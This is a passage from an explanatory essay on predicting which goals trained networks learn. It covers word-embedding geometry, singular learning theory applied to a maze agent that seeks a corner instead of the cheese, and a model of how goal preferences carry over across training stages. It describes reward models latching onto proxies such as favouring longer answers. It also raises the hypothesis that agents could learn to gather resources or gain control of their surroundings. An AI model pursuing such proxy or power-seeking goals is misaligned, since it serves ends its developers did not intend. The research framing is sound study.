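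If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, the theory also gives the sizes of the faster waves. The n-th wave has an amplitude proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²), where σ describes how slowly co-occurrence falls off. For σ = 1, the twice-yearly wave is about half as large as the yearly one. These smaller waves cause the ripples that researchers had seen in some of these shapes. The theory also predicts that historical years, which don't wrap around, form an open curve instead of a circle. The predictions matched word embeddings and the internal representations of large language models, and a model in which US states co-occur according to distance matched maps of the states well.

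Karkada and colleagues also removed all the co-occurrences of one month with another from the Wikipedia statistics, and embeddings of moderate size still put the months in the right order around a circle. They attribute this to the many other words that depend on the season. "Ski" occurs more with December and "beach" more with August, so the time of year leaves a pattern in thousands of entries of the table, and deleting a few of them has little effect. Adding only the most seasonal words to the months recovered the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not.

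Related work covers other kinds of meaning, including analogies and hierarchies. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of word statistics to derive why the embedding of "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". The result holds even after the relevant word pairs are deleted from the text. Karkada and colleagues listed hierarchies as a gap in their theory, but *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) has since derived them from co-occurrence that declines as words get farther apart on a tree of categories. In that work, adding dimensions to the embedding adds finer distinctions, much as more training does in the network that learned about canaries.

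The order of learning is less robust than the shapes. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the equations of Saxe and colleagues to a simplified model that predicts the next word. With a plain squared-error loss, the model learns the modes in the usual order, but with a weighted version it learns them all at the same time. Predicting which concept the model learns first therefore requires knowing the loss as well as the data.

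### Beliefs about a hidden process

Another line of work starts from what a perfect predictor would have to believe. Suppose a machine prints ones and zeros and has two hidden modes. The probability that it prints a 1 is 80% in mode A and 20% in mode B. Before each new symbol, it has a 10% chance of switching modes. An observer who initially considers both modes equally likely and then sees a 1 should be 80% confident that the machine is in mode A. Allowing for a possible switch before the next symbol lowers this to 74%, and seeing another 1 raises it to about 92%.

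Anyone who knows the machine's rules can work out every belief such an observer could reach. With three hidden modes, each belief is three probabilities that add up to 1, which correspond to a point in a triangle, so the reachable beliefs together form a shape. Adam Shai and colleagues reported that transformers, the type of network behind large language models, encode beliefs about a hidden process in a geometry that researchers can compute beforehand. Simon and colleagues cite the 2024 work by Shai and colleagues as one of the cases where the link between structure in the input and learned mechanisms is especially clear. Karkada and colleagues cite it, together with a 2026 follow-up, as evidence that such geometry depends little on the task or the architecture.

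This is probably the closest that learning theory has come to one of agent theory's basic notions, though that notion is belief, not preference. The observer should be 92% confident in mode A regardless of whether they have bet on the next symbol being a 1, bet on a 0, or have no stake in it.

### Where the names come from

None of these theories contains the concept of an animal or a month. Saxe and colleagues write that they "artificially labelled" the branches of the tree they used to generate hierarchical data. If they had called the canary "item 1" and flying "property 4", the singular values and learning times would have been the same. Similarly, Karkada and colleagues chose the twelve words for months and gave each a position in the year. Their theory would predict the same kind of circle for any other set of words with the same symmetry, such as the hours of the day.

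The theory predicts which structure in the data the network will learn, and a person who understands the data names it. This is still a prediction about content. If a calculation gives large weights to the words "goal", "league" and "striker", anyone who reads English can see that the feature is about football, even though the calculation doesn't use the idea of a sport and the researcher didn't need to propose football as a candidate. So for features of word embeddings, theory can come close to naming what the network learns.

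Predicting meaning is easier with words than with a mouse in a maze. Each row of M* has an English word attached, whereas a pattern over red, green and blue pixel grids has no ready-made label. A calculation of this kind might well have produced the division between red-grid and green-grid agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, but a person would still have had to recognize it. Their agents also differed by random seed, while the theories of word embeddings predict the same features for every run.

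### From representing the cheese to pursuing it

Even if a theorist could predict from the maze data that the mouse's network will contain a pattern of activity marking the position of the cheese, they would not know whether the mouse will go there. If we took a cheese-seeking network and swapped its final weights for "up" with those for "down", and those for "left" with those for "right", the activity in every earlier layer would be the same for any given grid, but the mouse would run away from the cheese. A theory of hidden representations alone would describe the two networks identically.

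The same caution applies to probes, the simple formulas researchers fit to read information from a network's activity. Karkada and colleagues prove that a linear probe can recover positions in time or space from the waves in their theory. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. They list separate evidence that language models use such shapes, for example to add months or decide where to break a line of text. They suggest dividing interpretability into two research programmes, one that predicts how representations and basic computations arise from training and one that describes how these combine to produce intelligent behaviour. They place their own work in the first, but the question of what goals a network learns belongs mostly in the second.

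Learning theory covers outputs as well as inputs. Each of Saxe and colleagues' modes includes an output half, the properties that the network will predict. If the outputs were moves instead of properties, a mode could pair "the cheese is to the left of the mouse" with "go left". When α is 0.01, the position of the cheese varies in only one episode in a hundred, so its correlation with the best move is about a hundred times weaker than when the cheese is always scattered. If the formula for learning time carried over, a crude forecast is that the network would take roughly a hundred times longer to learn that mode. This gives a reason why a corner-seeker might appear first, and the explanation doesn't rely on the concept of a goal.

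The calculation assumes that each grid is labelled with the best move. Reinforcement learning has no such labels, and the mouse's own behaviour determines which situations it meets and which moves earn reward. The table of correlations changes as the policy changes, so one cannot decompose it once before training and read off the order. To predict pursuit, a theory would also have to predict how the network chains its moves over many steps, in layouts that were not in the table, because a mouse that always moves straight towards the cheese could get stuck behind a wall.

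### Must a theory predict algorithms?

That problem has led some researchers to argue that a theory of deep learning has to describe algorithms as well as functions, because different algorithms can compute the same function, as x + x and 2x do. Their program-synthesis hypothesis is that training works because it searches efficiently for simple programs that explain the data and are built from reusable parts.

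Much of the evidence comes from studying the internals of small networks. In one experiment, a small transformer learns to add two numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 positions. It trains on perhaps 30% of the possible pairs and soon gets all of these right, but does no better than chance on the rest. After much more training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs jumps to nearly perfect within a few thousand steps.

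Researchers found that during the jump the network had begun placing the numbers on circles. It adds two numbers by combining their angles with trigonometric identities, then picks the answer whose angle best matches the sum. This works for every pair, including pairs that weren't in the training data. The training loss was already close to its minimum while the network was memorizing, so a better fit to the data can't fully explain the change. According to the hypothesis, the change came from a preference for the more compact solution.

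The theoretical ideal behind this is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. If a network's goal is part of its program, like the reward component in PlaNet's planner, a theory that predicted the program would also predict the goal. Predicting only the network's outputs on the training data would not be enough, because the lookup table and the route-finder give the same outputs on that data.

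There are several objections, and supporters of the hypothesis concede some of them:

- Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, even in principle, because it is uncomputable. Gradient descent changes continuous parameters a little at a time, which is nothing like searching through a list of programs, and it isn't clear why the two should end up in similar places.
- The evidence shows that networks can learn algorithms. It doesn't show that they usually do. Researchers understand best the networks that happened to learn something understandable, so the known cases may not be typical.
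- A conventional computer has instructions and subroutines that its designers defined. A network has none, so it is unclear what counts as its program or how to measure the program's length.

Simon and colleagues treat the central claim, that deep networks favour simple functions, as unresolved. They write that people widely believe it but that nobody has made it precise outside highly specific settings, and they list several candidate measures of simplicity without choosing one.

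Even if the hypothesis is right, a preference for short programs may not favour the intended goal. If the cheese is always in the corner, "go left to the wall, then up" is a shorter program than "find the cheese and work out a route to it". Program length also gives no reason to choose between the red grid and the green grid. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of episodes, the longer program gets slightly more reward, and the prediction depends on how much extra complexity that gain can justify. Working that out requires a measure of complexity that applies to neural networks. One candidate is the local learning coefficient, which comes from the shape of the loss or regret around a solution.

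## Can the geometry of the loss landscape tell which goal training will favour?

The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his students have developed over some twenty years. A Bayesian learner spreads its confidence over all possible parameter settings and shifts it as data arrive, rather than adjusting a single setting. Where the confidence ends up depends on the shape of a landscape in which each parameter setting is a location and its loss or regret is the height.

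### Many parameter settings, one function

A ReLU, a common type of artificial neuron, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we double a ReLU's threshold and incoming weights and halve its outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. Other ways of changing the weights without changing the function depend on the solution the network has found. The 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* explains that a neuron whose total is negative for every input always outputs zero, so its outgoing weights can take any value. A network that needs fewer working neurons therefore has more parameter settings that compute its function.

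The mathematician Daniel Murfet tells Filan in the interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that the doubling-and-halving freedom is boring because every such network has it. He is interested in freedoms that vary from one solution to another, which he calls degeneracies. A degeneracy is a way to change the parameters without changing what the network does.

Classical statistics assumes that any change to a model's parameters changes the model. If so, a Bayesian learner's confidence settles into a bell curve around the single best setting as data accumulate. Neural networks break this assumption, so statisticians call them singular models. In a singular model, confidence can be concentrated in one region of the landscape for a while and then jump to another region with a very different kind of solution.

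### What the learning coefficient measures

Suppose a network has ten parameters, and near one of its solutions the regret rises above its minimum by x₁² + x₂² + … + x₈². Only eight of the parameters affect the regret there. Murfet's rule for such cases is that the local learning coefficient, λ, is half the number of squares, so here it is 4. A solution where all ten parameters affect the regret in this way has a λ of 5.

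The general definition of λ uses the volume of parameter settings near a solution that have regret within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks in proportion to ε^λ. If we make ε a hundred times smaller, the volume around the eight-square solution falls by a factor of 100⁴, or 100 million, and the volume around the ten-square solution falls by a factor of 100⁵, or 10 billion. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that many nearby settings do almost as well, so the learner doesn't have to specify the parameters very precisely.

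Volume matters because of how a Bayesian learner assigns weight. After n episodes, each setting gets a weight of roughly e^(−nG), where G is its regret, multiplied by a starting weight called the prior. The weights of all the settings together form the posterior. Near a solution with regret G₀ and a single squared direction, the weight is e^(−nG₀) × e^(−nx²). With 100 episodes, the second factor is sizeable only if x is within about 0.1 of zero, and with 10,000 episodes only if it is within about 0.01. The width of the region that counts therefore shrinks as n^(−1/2). With k squared directions it shrinks as n^(−k/2), which is n^(−λ). The region's total weight is then about e^(−nG₀) × n^(−λ), and taking minus the natural logarithm gives the free energy:

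F = nG₀ + λ log n.

The region with the lowest F holds the most weight. The name "free energy" comes from physics, where it balances energy against entropy in a similar way. The formula leaves out smaller terms, including the effect of the prior, which matter less as n grows.

### When a worse policy wins

Compare a simple policy with a complex one that has lower regret. Let ΔG be the amount of regret the complex policy saves and Δλ the extra complexity it needs. Its free energy is lower, and it holds more of the weight, once

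n / log n > Δλ / ΔG.

Before that point, the simple policy has more weight even though it earns less reward, because the learner hasn't yet seen enough episodes for the difference in regret to outweigh the extra precision the better policy needs. Since n grows faster than log n, the better policy always ends up with more weight if ΔG is above zero.

If the cheese is always in the corner, however, ΔG between the corner-seeker and the cheese-seeker is zero, and the ratio of their weights is about n^Δλ in favour of the simpler one. With a complexity gap of 1 and a million episodes, that ratio is a million to one, ignoring the omitted terms. So the theory predicts a preference between goals that earn the same reward, and more data of the same kind strengthens that preference.

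It also implies that some goals will remain tied. On a black background, swapping the red and green grids turns one kind of yellow-line agent into the other without changing the reward or λ, so each kind should get equal weight. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did find a roughly even split, although this can be predicted from the symmetry without computing λ.

### From labelled data to rewards

Watanabe's results concern models that predict data, and Elliott and colleagues extended them to reinforcement learning. They treat each episode as one sample, whose loss is the best expected reward from that starting position minus the reward the agent got. The weight given to a policy falls exponentially as its total loss grows, following an older idea that links optimal control to probability.

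The episodes usually come from policies other than the one being evaluated, such as earlier versions of the same network. To correct for this, Elliott and colleagues multiply each episode's cost by its probability under the evaluated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The environment's contribution to these probabilities cancels, so the ratio depends only on the two policies' action probabilities. An episode counts double if the evaluated policy was twice as likely to take the same actions as the policy that produced it.

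Their theorem states that the posterior weight near a minimum of the regret then follows the same formula as before, with regret in place of prediction error. It needs several conditions:

- No possible episode earns more than the best expected reward from its starting position. This holds in the mouse's grid, where every move has a certain outcome. It fails if luck is involved. If the best policy gets a prize of 1 half the time, its expected reward is 0.5, and an episode that wins the prize has a cost of −0.5.
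- At a minimum that isn't the best one overall, the random variation in the estimated regret has to shrink fast enough as the true regret approaches its value at the minimum. At the best policies this follows from the condition on luck, but elsewhere someone has to check it.
- The policy has to depend on the parameters in an especially smooth way, and the network must be able to represent an optimal policy.

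The mouse's network meets the last condition only approximately. Its ReLU neurons have a kink at zero, and the best policy requires giving some moves a probability of exactly zero, which the network never does. A bigger concern is that the formula applies around local minima, where no small change lowers the regret. If we could adjust the moves for each arrangement separately, seeking the corner would not be a local minimum. When the cheese is one step to the right of the mouse, even a tiny probability of moving right would lower the regret. A network's parameters affect many arrangements together, so it may still get stuck seeking the corner, but this is an additional assumption.

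### The mouse's three phases

Elliott and colleagues predicted from the theory that regret would fall in sudden drops between plateaus and that λ would rise at each drop. They tested both predictions with ordinary training, focusing on runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 because these settings most often produced two clear transitions. With these settings, the cheese is in the top-left corner in about 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest.

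Early in training, the mouse moves up half the time and left half the time regardless of what it observes. Later it takes a shortest path to the corner, and passes through the cheese on the way if it can. Eventually it goes straight to the cheese wherever it is. Over 25 runs with different random seeds, the estimates of λ were:

| Phase | Mean λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Up or left at random | 28.42 | 5.65 |
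| To the corner, by way of the cheese if possible | 126.17 | 47.04 |
| To the cheese | 328.69 | 85.21 |

The order matches the prediction. The layer sizes that Elliott and colleagues list add up to nearly 200,000 parameters, so without degeneracies the model would have a λ of nearly 100,000. Even the cheese-seeker's estimate is a tiny fraction of that.

λ seems to measure something different from regret. If it were a linear function of regret, the average values for the three phases would lie on a straight line, but a statistical test on 23 runs rejected this (p ≈ 0.0001). Late in training, once the mouse seeks the cheese, its policy and regret barely change, but the estimate of λ slowly falls, as if the network were coming to compute the same policy in simpler ways.

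Not every run went through all three phases. When α was 0.6 or 0.7 and γ was 0.99, the mouse skipped the corner phase. A higher γ discounts delayed reward less, so the mouse loses less by wavering between up and left. Elliott and colleagues also fitted the equation −180 + 688α + 15/(1 − γ) to the number of training steps before the mouse leaves the up-or-left phase for the corner phase. It fits very well, with an R² of 0.993, but they did not derive it from the theory.

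To estimate λ, they start at the trained parameters, repeatedly add random noise while pulling the network back towards low regret and its starting point, and measure how much the regret rises on average. With their settings, λ is 1,000 times this rise, so an estimate of 28 means a rise of 0.028 and one of 329 means a rise of 0.329. A rise of 0.329 is large for a game in which no episode is worth more than 1, which suggests that the sampling moves quite far from the cheese-seeking policy. Murfet told Filan that he trusts changes in such estimates more than their absolute values. Researchers have confirmed that the method is accurate in deep linear networks, where they know the true coefficients, but they can't check it this way in language models.

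### A worked example, and how far training departs from it

The move from the corner phase to the cheese phase raises λ by about 202.5. If it lowers regret by 0.01, the posterior switches to the cheese-seeker when n / log n reaches 20,250, at about 252,000 episodes. If it lowers regret by only 0.005, the switch comes at about 534,000 episodes, slightly more than twice as many.

These gaps correspond to grids in which the cheese is rarely out of the corner. A mouse that moves only up and left misses the cheese whenever the cheese is to its right or below it, as in 10,285 of the 14,520 arrangements. By exact count, with γ at 0.98, the mouse loses about 0.62 in reward per randomly scattered episode, so the regret gap is about 0.62α. Gaps of 0.01 and 0.005 therefore correspond to α of about 0.016 and 0.008, assuming that the coefficients measured at α = 0.6 still apply.

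This calculation illustrates the Bayesian formula and does not predict what gradient descent will do. At α = 0.6, where Elliott and colleagues measured the coefficients, the regret gap is about 0.37, and the formula gives a switch after roughly 4,600 episodes. One training step uses 9,600 copies of the game in parallel, so the Bayesian learner would have switched during the first step. In the run they show in detail, the mouse was still heading for the corner after 2,000 steps, or at least 19 million episodes.

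A mismatch by a factor of thousands doesn't contradict the claims of Elliott and colleagues, which are only about the order of the phases and the direction in which λ moves. The formula holds for large n and drops terms that could matter at 4,600 episodes. The theory also allows a constant β that scales how strongly regret counts against a policy, and the example sets it to 1. Elliott and colleagues add that a different prior could delay a switch or remove it.

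More fundamentally, nobody has worked out how the posterior relates to the results of gradient descent. A Bayesian learner compares all regions of the landscape at once, however far apart they are. Gradient descent starts at one random point and takes small steps, so it could miss a region with a low free energy because no downhill path leads there. Elliott and colleagues call the precise relationship an open challenge. Murfet told Filan much the same, and added that the link is hardest to make when two solutions are far apart and completely different.

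Some evidence suggests that the two processes resemble each other. Deep linear networks of the kind Saxe and colleagues studied move through increasingly complex solutions, and Murfet regards this as the same phenomenon. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite work on small transformers in which training first approached a solution with a lower λ and then moved to one with a higher λ. But in that case the simpler solution generalized, while the more complex one memorized the training tasks. So a preference for low λ can help designers as well as hurt them, and longer training can move a network away from the solution they wanted.

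The grid also can't test behaviour out of distribution, because all 14,520 arrangements can occur in training whenever α is above zero. Elliott and colleagues suggest adding inner walls and using different mazes for training and measurement.

### The same numbers in a mirror

Reflecting the grid, like rotating it, should change where the mouse runs but not its regret curve. Suppose the cheese is usually at the top right, so that a left-right reflection moves it to the top left. For any parameter setting of the original network, we can reverse the filters from left to right, rearrange the later weights to match, and swap the outputs for "left" and "right". The resulting policy is the mirror image of the original, and its regret in the mirrored grid equals the original policy's regret in the original grid.

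This procedure only rearranges parameters, so every region of low regret in one landscape has a counterpart of the same shape and size in the other. The two landscapes therefore have the same λ for each pair of mirrored policies, the same free energy at each n, and the same point at which the posterior switches. One mouse runs to the top left and the other to the top right, but a calculation that uses only regret and λ can't determine which is which.

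The argument assumes that the architecture and the prior treat left and right alike. Convolutional layers do, because the network could also learn the mirror image of any filter. In Elliott and colleagues' network, one pooling step, which merges neighbouring cells, is slightly lopsided, so the numbers there should match closely but not perfectly.

A version of the same problem occurs even when nobody reflects the grid. In a few runs, Elliott and colleagues found an extra phase in which the mouse never moves right but otherwise finds the cheese. The grid looks the same if we swap its rows and columns, since the top-left corner stays in place, so this phase has a twin in which the mouse never moves down. The twins should have the same regret and the same λ, so chance would have to determine which one appears.

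Elliott and colleagues named the phases themselves and defined each as a condition on the policy, such as giving no probability to right or down in any arrangement. A program then measured how close the network was to satisfying each condition. From regret and λ alone, they would have seen two jumps but could not have told that either involved a corner.

λ can still show changes that the reward hides. Elliott and colleagues also estimated it using only grids with the cheese in the corner, where the corner-seeker and the cheese-seeker are both perfect. The estimate still often spiked or changed direction when the mouse switched from one policy to the other. These estimates were much noisier, but they suggest that the coefficient can work as an alarm for a change inside the network that its training score would miss. Someone would then have to find out what had changed.

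So the coefficient is suited to ranking solutions. Murfet told Filan that if someone already knows two qualitatively different solutions to a problem and can measure or derive their coefficients, the theory can indicate which one the posterior will favour. Measuring the coefficients requires a network that implements each solution. Elliott and colleagues got their networks by training them, so they ranked the solutions only after training had produced them. To rank the corner goal and the cheese goal before training, a theorist would have to derive both coefficients from the architecture and the grid, or build a network by hand for each goal and measure its coefficient.

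### Content enters through the data

Pepin Lehalleur, Jesse Hoogland, Murfet and their co-authors think the content of a goal comes from the training data. In their view, patterns in the data shape the landscape, the landscape shapes the course of training, and training produces internal structures that determine how the network behaves in new situations. The mirror argument fits this view, because reflecting the grid changes the data, and the goal changes with it. Researchers in this programme do not claim that a single number contains a goal. They want to work out how data leads to structure and how structure leads to generalization, and λ is one of the quantities that could help.

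The talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* gives two reasons for concentrating on data. The same architecture trained on different data sets produces completely different models, and different architectures trained on the same data often develop similar representations. These are fair reasons to think data is the main influence, but the split between red-grid and green-grid agents shows that it isn't the only one.

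Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues divide the work into reading and writing. Reading would mean inferring a network's internal algorithms from the shape of the landscape around it, for example by measuring how λ for one part of the network responds to small changes in the data (its susceptibilities). Writing, which they call patterning, would mean choosing training data that produce the structures researchers want. The talk compares patterning to materials science, where physicists can sometimes start from the properties they want and work out a recipe for the material. It also mentions a simple experiment in which a researcher changed the training data to remove one feature from a model.

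For reinforcement learning, Elliott and colleagues propose automatically adjusting the mix of starting positions so that the landscape favours the behaviour designers want. They compare this to training methods that seek out situations with high regret. Designers would first have to specify the behaviour as something measurable, such as how often the mouse reaches cheese outside the corner. If they can already generate the grids to measure that, they could train on those grids instead. Patterning would offer more if a small set of test grids could show how to adjust a much larger training set, or if it worked for behaviour designers can recognize but not reward.

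A complete map from data to structure would bring us closer to identifying a network's goals than anything in the mouse experiment does. Given the grids, it would predict an internal structure that responds to the top-left corner and drives the mouse there. People would still have to recognize that structure as corner-seeking, just as they had to recognize the twelve points on a circle as months. The programme has not produced such a map, and *You Are What You Eat* mainly argues that safe AI requires one.

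### Which simple goals might training favour?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the trade-off to a choice between a simple solution that the designers don't want and a complex one that they do. Suppose developers specify good behaviour with a constitution and thousands of pages of rules, and the intended behaviour is the unique best fit to all of it. A rough heuristic that follows the rules in most cases may be far less complex. With finite data, the posterior can then favour the heuristic, even though the specification contains no mistake. The researchers add that compressing a finished model to run on a phone or a robot also tends to trade some performance for lower complexity, which could make the problem worse.

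Elliott and colleagues give an example from language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then use its scores as the reward. Studies have found that reward models learn simple rules, such as favouring longer answers or lists. If "longer is better" fits the comparisons almost as well as an accurate judgement of quality, the free energy formula favours it until there is enough data.

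Their most ambitious suggestion concerns agents that train in many different environments. The best policy would recognize each environment and tailor its actions to it. But gathering resources or gaining control of the surroundings may help in most environments, and one such habit may be simpler to represent than many tailored strategies. If so, the posterior could favour an agent that always gathers resources over one that earns more reward. The idea that many aims call for the same intermediate steps is called instrumental convergence, and it came from arguments about what rational agents would want. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also treat it as a hypothesis about data, that large networks will repeatedly discover this pattern because it is useful in so many situations.

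This prediction concerns the content of a goal, but that content comes from people thinking about environments. The geometry adds a condition under which the general habit would beat the tailored strategies. Elliott and colleagues offer the prediction as a possibility and did not test it. In experiments by Langosco and colleagues, agents kept collecting keys they no longer needed. This looks like a small example, but the scarcity of keys in training may explain the habit, and the study did not measure complexity. A test would train agents across many mazes, then compare the λ of an agent that hoards with that of one that takes only what each maze requires. The result could go either way, since a network that already recognizes its environment for other reasons might need little extra complexity to adapt its behaviour to it.

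Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that their programme must also allow for a policy that shapes its own training data. The theorem of Elliott and colleagues covers part of this, because it allows the episodes to come from a changing series of policies, provided the series settles down. However, it takes the series as given. A mouse that happens to find the cheese far from the corner several times early in training will later collect different episodes from one that doesn't, and the free energy formula can't predict which of these histories a particular run will have.

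## Can an agent's preferences be predicted from its training history?

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by choosing the training histories themselves. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents on one goal, or on two goals in turn, and measured which objects each agent preferred in new situations. They built a simple model that predicts those preferences from a description of the training. They were interested in sequences because developers also train language models in stages, but maze agents take little enough compute to train by the hundred.

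### Training on coloured shapes

Each maze is a grid of 8 by 8 cells, and every cell has a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent sees the maze as a 128 by 128 pixel image. A training maze contains a goal object, such as a red cross, in a random place. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other move. The episode ends when the agent reaches the object or after 200 moves. Since the object could be anywhere, running to a fixed corner isn't a reliable way to get the reward. But an agent trained on red crosses could still end up seeking red things, crosses, or only red crosses.

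The goals came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations for 3 million steps. They then copied each agent eight times and trained the copies for another 3 million steps, each on a red or black object of one of the four shapes. This made 96 two-stage agents and 108 in all. They later brought the total to 298 by training agents in mazes that also held a distractor, a second object that gives no reward.

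Each test maze contained two objects and gave no reward signal. Brown and Young added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

### Do the agents have preferences at all?

During training, the agents never had to choose between two rewarding objects, so they could have chosen erratically between them. They could also have preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses, in which case it would make little sense to ask which object they preferred most.

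Brown and Young tested for this with Elo scores, which chess federations use to rate players. Each object gets one score per agent, and the difference between two objects' scores predicts how often the agent will choose one over the other. On a scale where a difference of 1 means the agent picks the higher-scoring object 73% of the time, a difference of 2 means 88%. So if an agent picks red crosses over red rings 73% of the time, and red rings over blue rings 73% of the time, it should pick red crosses over blue rings 88% of the time.

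They fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's comparisons and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the held-out pairs, excluding pairs whose observed rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. For each agent, 24 scores can summarize 276 comparisons with fairly little loss.

The agents roughly satisfied a probabilistic version of the consistency that von Neumann and Morgenstern required of preferences, although nobody trained them to. We can therefore say definitely what an agent prefers in the behavioural sense, at least for these objects. This doesn't show that the agent represents a goal or makes plans, because a network that added its reaction to an object's colour to its reaction to the object's shape would also get consistent scores.

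Some of the choices must also be accidents. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek put an invisible object in their small mazes, an agent stepped on it about 20% of the time on its way to a yellow line. An agent with a firm preference can therefore choose its preferred object well under 100% of the time, because it sometimes runs into the other one on the way.

### Early goals leave traces

Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued a feature such as "red" by averaging its scores for all the objects with that feature. Shape usually mattered more than colour. The cross mattered most and black mattered least, perhaps because the walls were also black. Individual agents differed, though. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, while the one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and cared only weakly about diamonds.

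After training on their second goal, the two-stage agents kept much of the value they had placed on features that appeared only in the first. For example, one agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses. It came to value crosses, but it still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on red crosses.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened it and the new feature gained little. For example, an agent trained on a red object of another shape before red crosses ended up valuing crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses from the start. The first agent's value for red had grown instead.

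This may be because some agents already pursued a feature of the new goal. In the training curves, an agent's reward usually drops when the rewarded goal changes and then recovers quickly, but these agents' reward didn't drop at all. For example, an agent that already prefers red things will run to a red cross and earn the reward without learning anything about crosses, so the reward does little to teach it about them.

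### Ten numbers in place of 4.8 million

Brown and Young's model, latent policy gradients, describes an agent by ten numbers, the latent variables, instead of the 4.8 million parameters in its network. Ten matches the number of features (four colours and six shapes), though they found that eight worked as well.

In the simplest version, each latent variable is the value of one feature, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. If red is worth 2 and cross is worth 2, a red cross is worth 4. Doing nothing is worth 0. When an agent faces objects a and b with values vₐ and v_b, the model predicts that it will reach a first with probability

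e^(vₐ) / (e^(vₐ) + e^(v_b) + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

The model then imitates reinforcement learning, but on the ten numbers. Let p be the probability that the agent reaches its training goal when that is the only object in the maze. Each simulated step changes the latent variables in the direction that most increases

J = p + τh(p).

The first term is the chance of success. The second, h(p), is the entropy, which is largest when p is one half and zero when the outcome is certain. This term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable, and the constant τ sets its strength. If v is the goal's value, the slope of J with respect to v is (1 − τv) × p(1 − p). The slope is positive while v is below 1/τ and zero at 1/τ, so training raises v to 1/τ and then stops. Without the entropy term, v would rise forever.

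A table of numbers called the saliency matrix, S, allows for differences between features. Its diagonal entries set how readily each feature gains value. The other entries allow for feature confusion, in which training on one feature also raises or lowers the value of another. With the matrix included, an object's value is φ·Sw, where w is the list of latent variables and φ is a list with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the rest. One stage of training then changes w to

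w + [(1/τ − φ·Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

The bracket contains the goal's shortfall (its target value minus its present value) divided by a measure of how salient its features are. The rest of the formula distributes the increase among the features.

The settings of w that give the goal exactly its target value form a flat surface, called a hyperplane. Training moves w to the nearest point on this surface, which is called a projection. A second stage of training then projects the result onto the hyperplane for the second goal. Each projection makes the smallest change that gives the new goal its target value, so anything in w that is irrelevant to that goal keeps its old value.

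### A red cross, then a red ring

Suppose the only features are red, cross and ring, with their values listed in that order. Suppose also that the target value is 4, all features are equally salient, there is no feature confusion, and the values start at (0, 0, 0).

Suppose an agent values an object by adding its weights for the object's features, and all the weights start at 0. It first trains on a red cross with a target value of 4. Red and cross share the increase equally, so the agent's weights for red, cross and ring become (2, 2, 0). It then trains on a red ring with the same target. The ring is already worth 2 because it is red, so red and ring gain only 1 each, and the weights become (3, 2, 1). Another agent that trains only on the red ring ends with weights of (2, 0, 2).

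These numbers reproduce the main findings. Crosses kept their value of 2 through a stage without crosses. The value of red rose from 2 to 3. The ring reached a value of only 1, half of what it reaches when the agent trains on the ring alone.

The red ring is now worth 4, but the red cross is worth 3 + 2 = 5. The model therefore predicts that the agent prefers its first goal to its latest one and, if it has to choose, goes for the cross about 73% of the time. This happens because the second stage made everything red more valuable, including the cross.

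If the agent trains on the ring first and the cross second, it goes from (2, 0, 2) to (3, 1, 2). The ring is then worth 5 and the cross 4, and the preference reverses to 73 to 27 in favor of the ring. Both agents trained on the same two goals for the same amount of time, and both reliably reach either goal when it is alone. A developer who checked only whether each agent could reach its latest goal would see no difference between them.

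The example's target of 4 keeps the arithmetic easy but is higher than the one that fits the real agents. Brown and Young's fitted τ is 0.698, which gives a target of about 1.43 and predicts that an agent reaches a lone training goal about 81% of the time. With that target, the preference in the example shrinks to about 59 to 41. Including the fitted saliencies and starting values strengthens the predicted preference to 68 to 32 for the cross when the cross comes first, and 61 to 39 for the ring when the ring comes first.

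The measured order effects are in the same direction. Among pairs of agents that trained on the same two goals in opposite orders, the cross shape often had a much lower value when it came second, provided the goals shared a feature. Brown and Young observed no strong effect of order when the goals shared no feature. This is consistent with the example, where training on a blue diamond and a red cross gives both objects a value of 4 in either order.

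The model can also predict that later training will lower the value an agent places on an earlier goal. For example, the fitted similarity between a black cross and a red ring is negative, so training on the ring would lower the value the agent had learned to place on the cross.

### How well the predictions hold up

The model has 57 adjustable parameters, of which 55 are in the saliency matrix and the other two are τ and a common starting value for the latent variables. Brown and Young fitted them to the choices of the 298 agents, about 82,000 combinations of agent and test pair. All the agents share these parameters, so the model's predictions differ between agents only because their training histories differ.

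The researchers scored each prediction by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the observed choices, which is 0 for a perfect match. They also tried simplified versions, one that treated the two stages as simultaneous and another that used only the last stage.

| Model | All 298 agents | Agents held out of the fit | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
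|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
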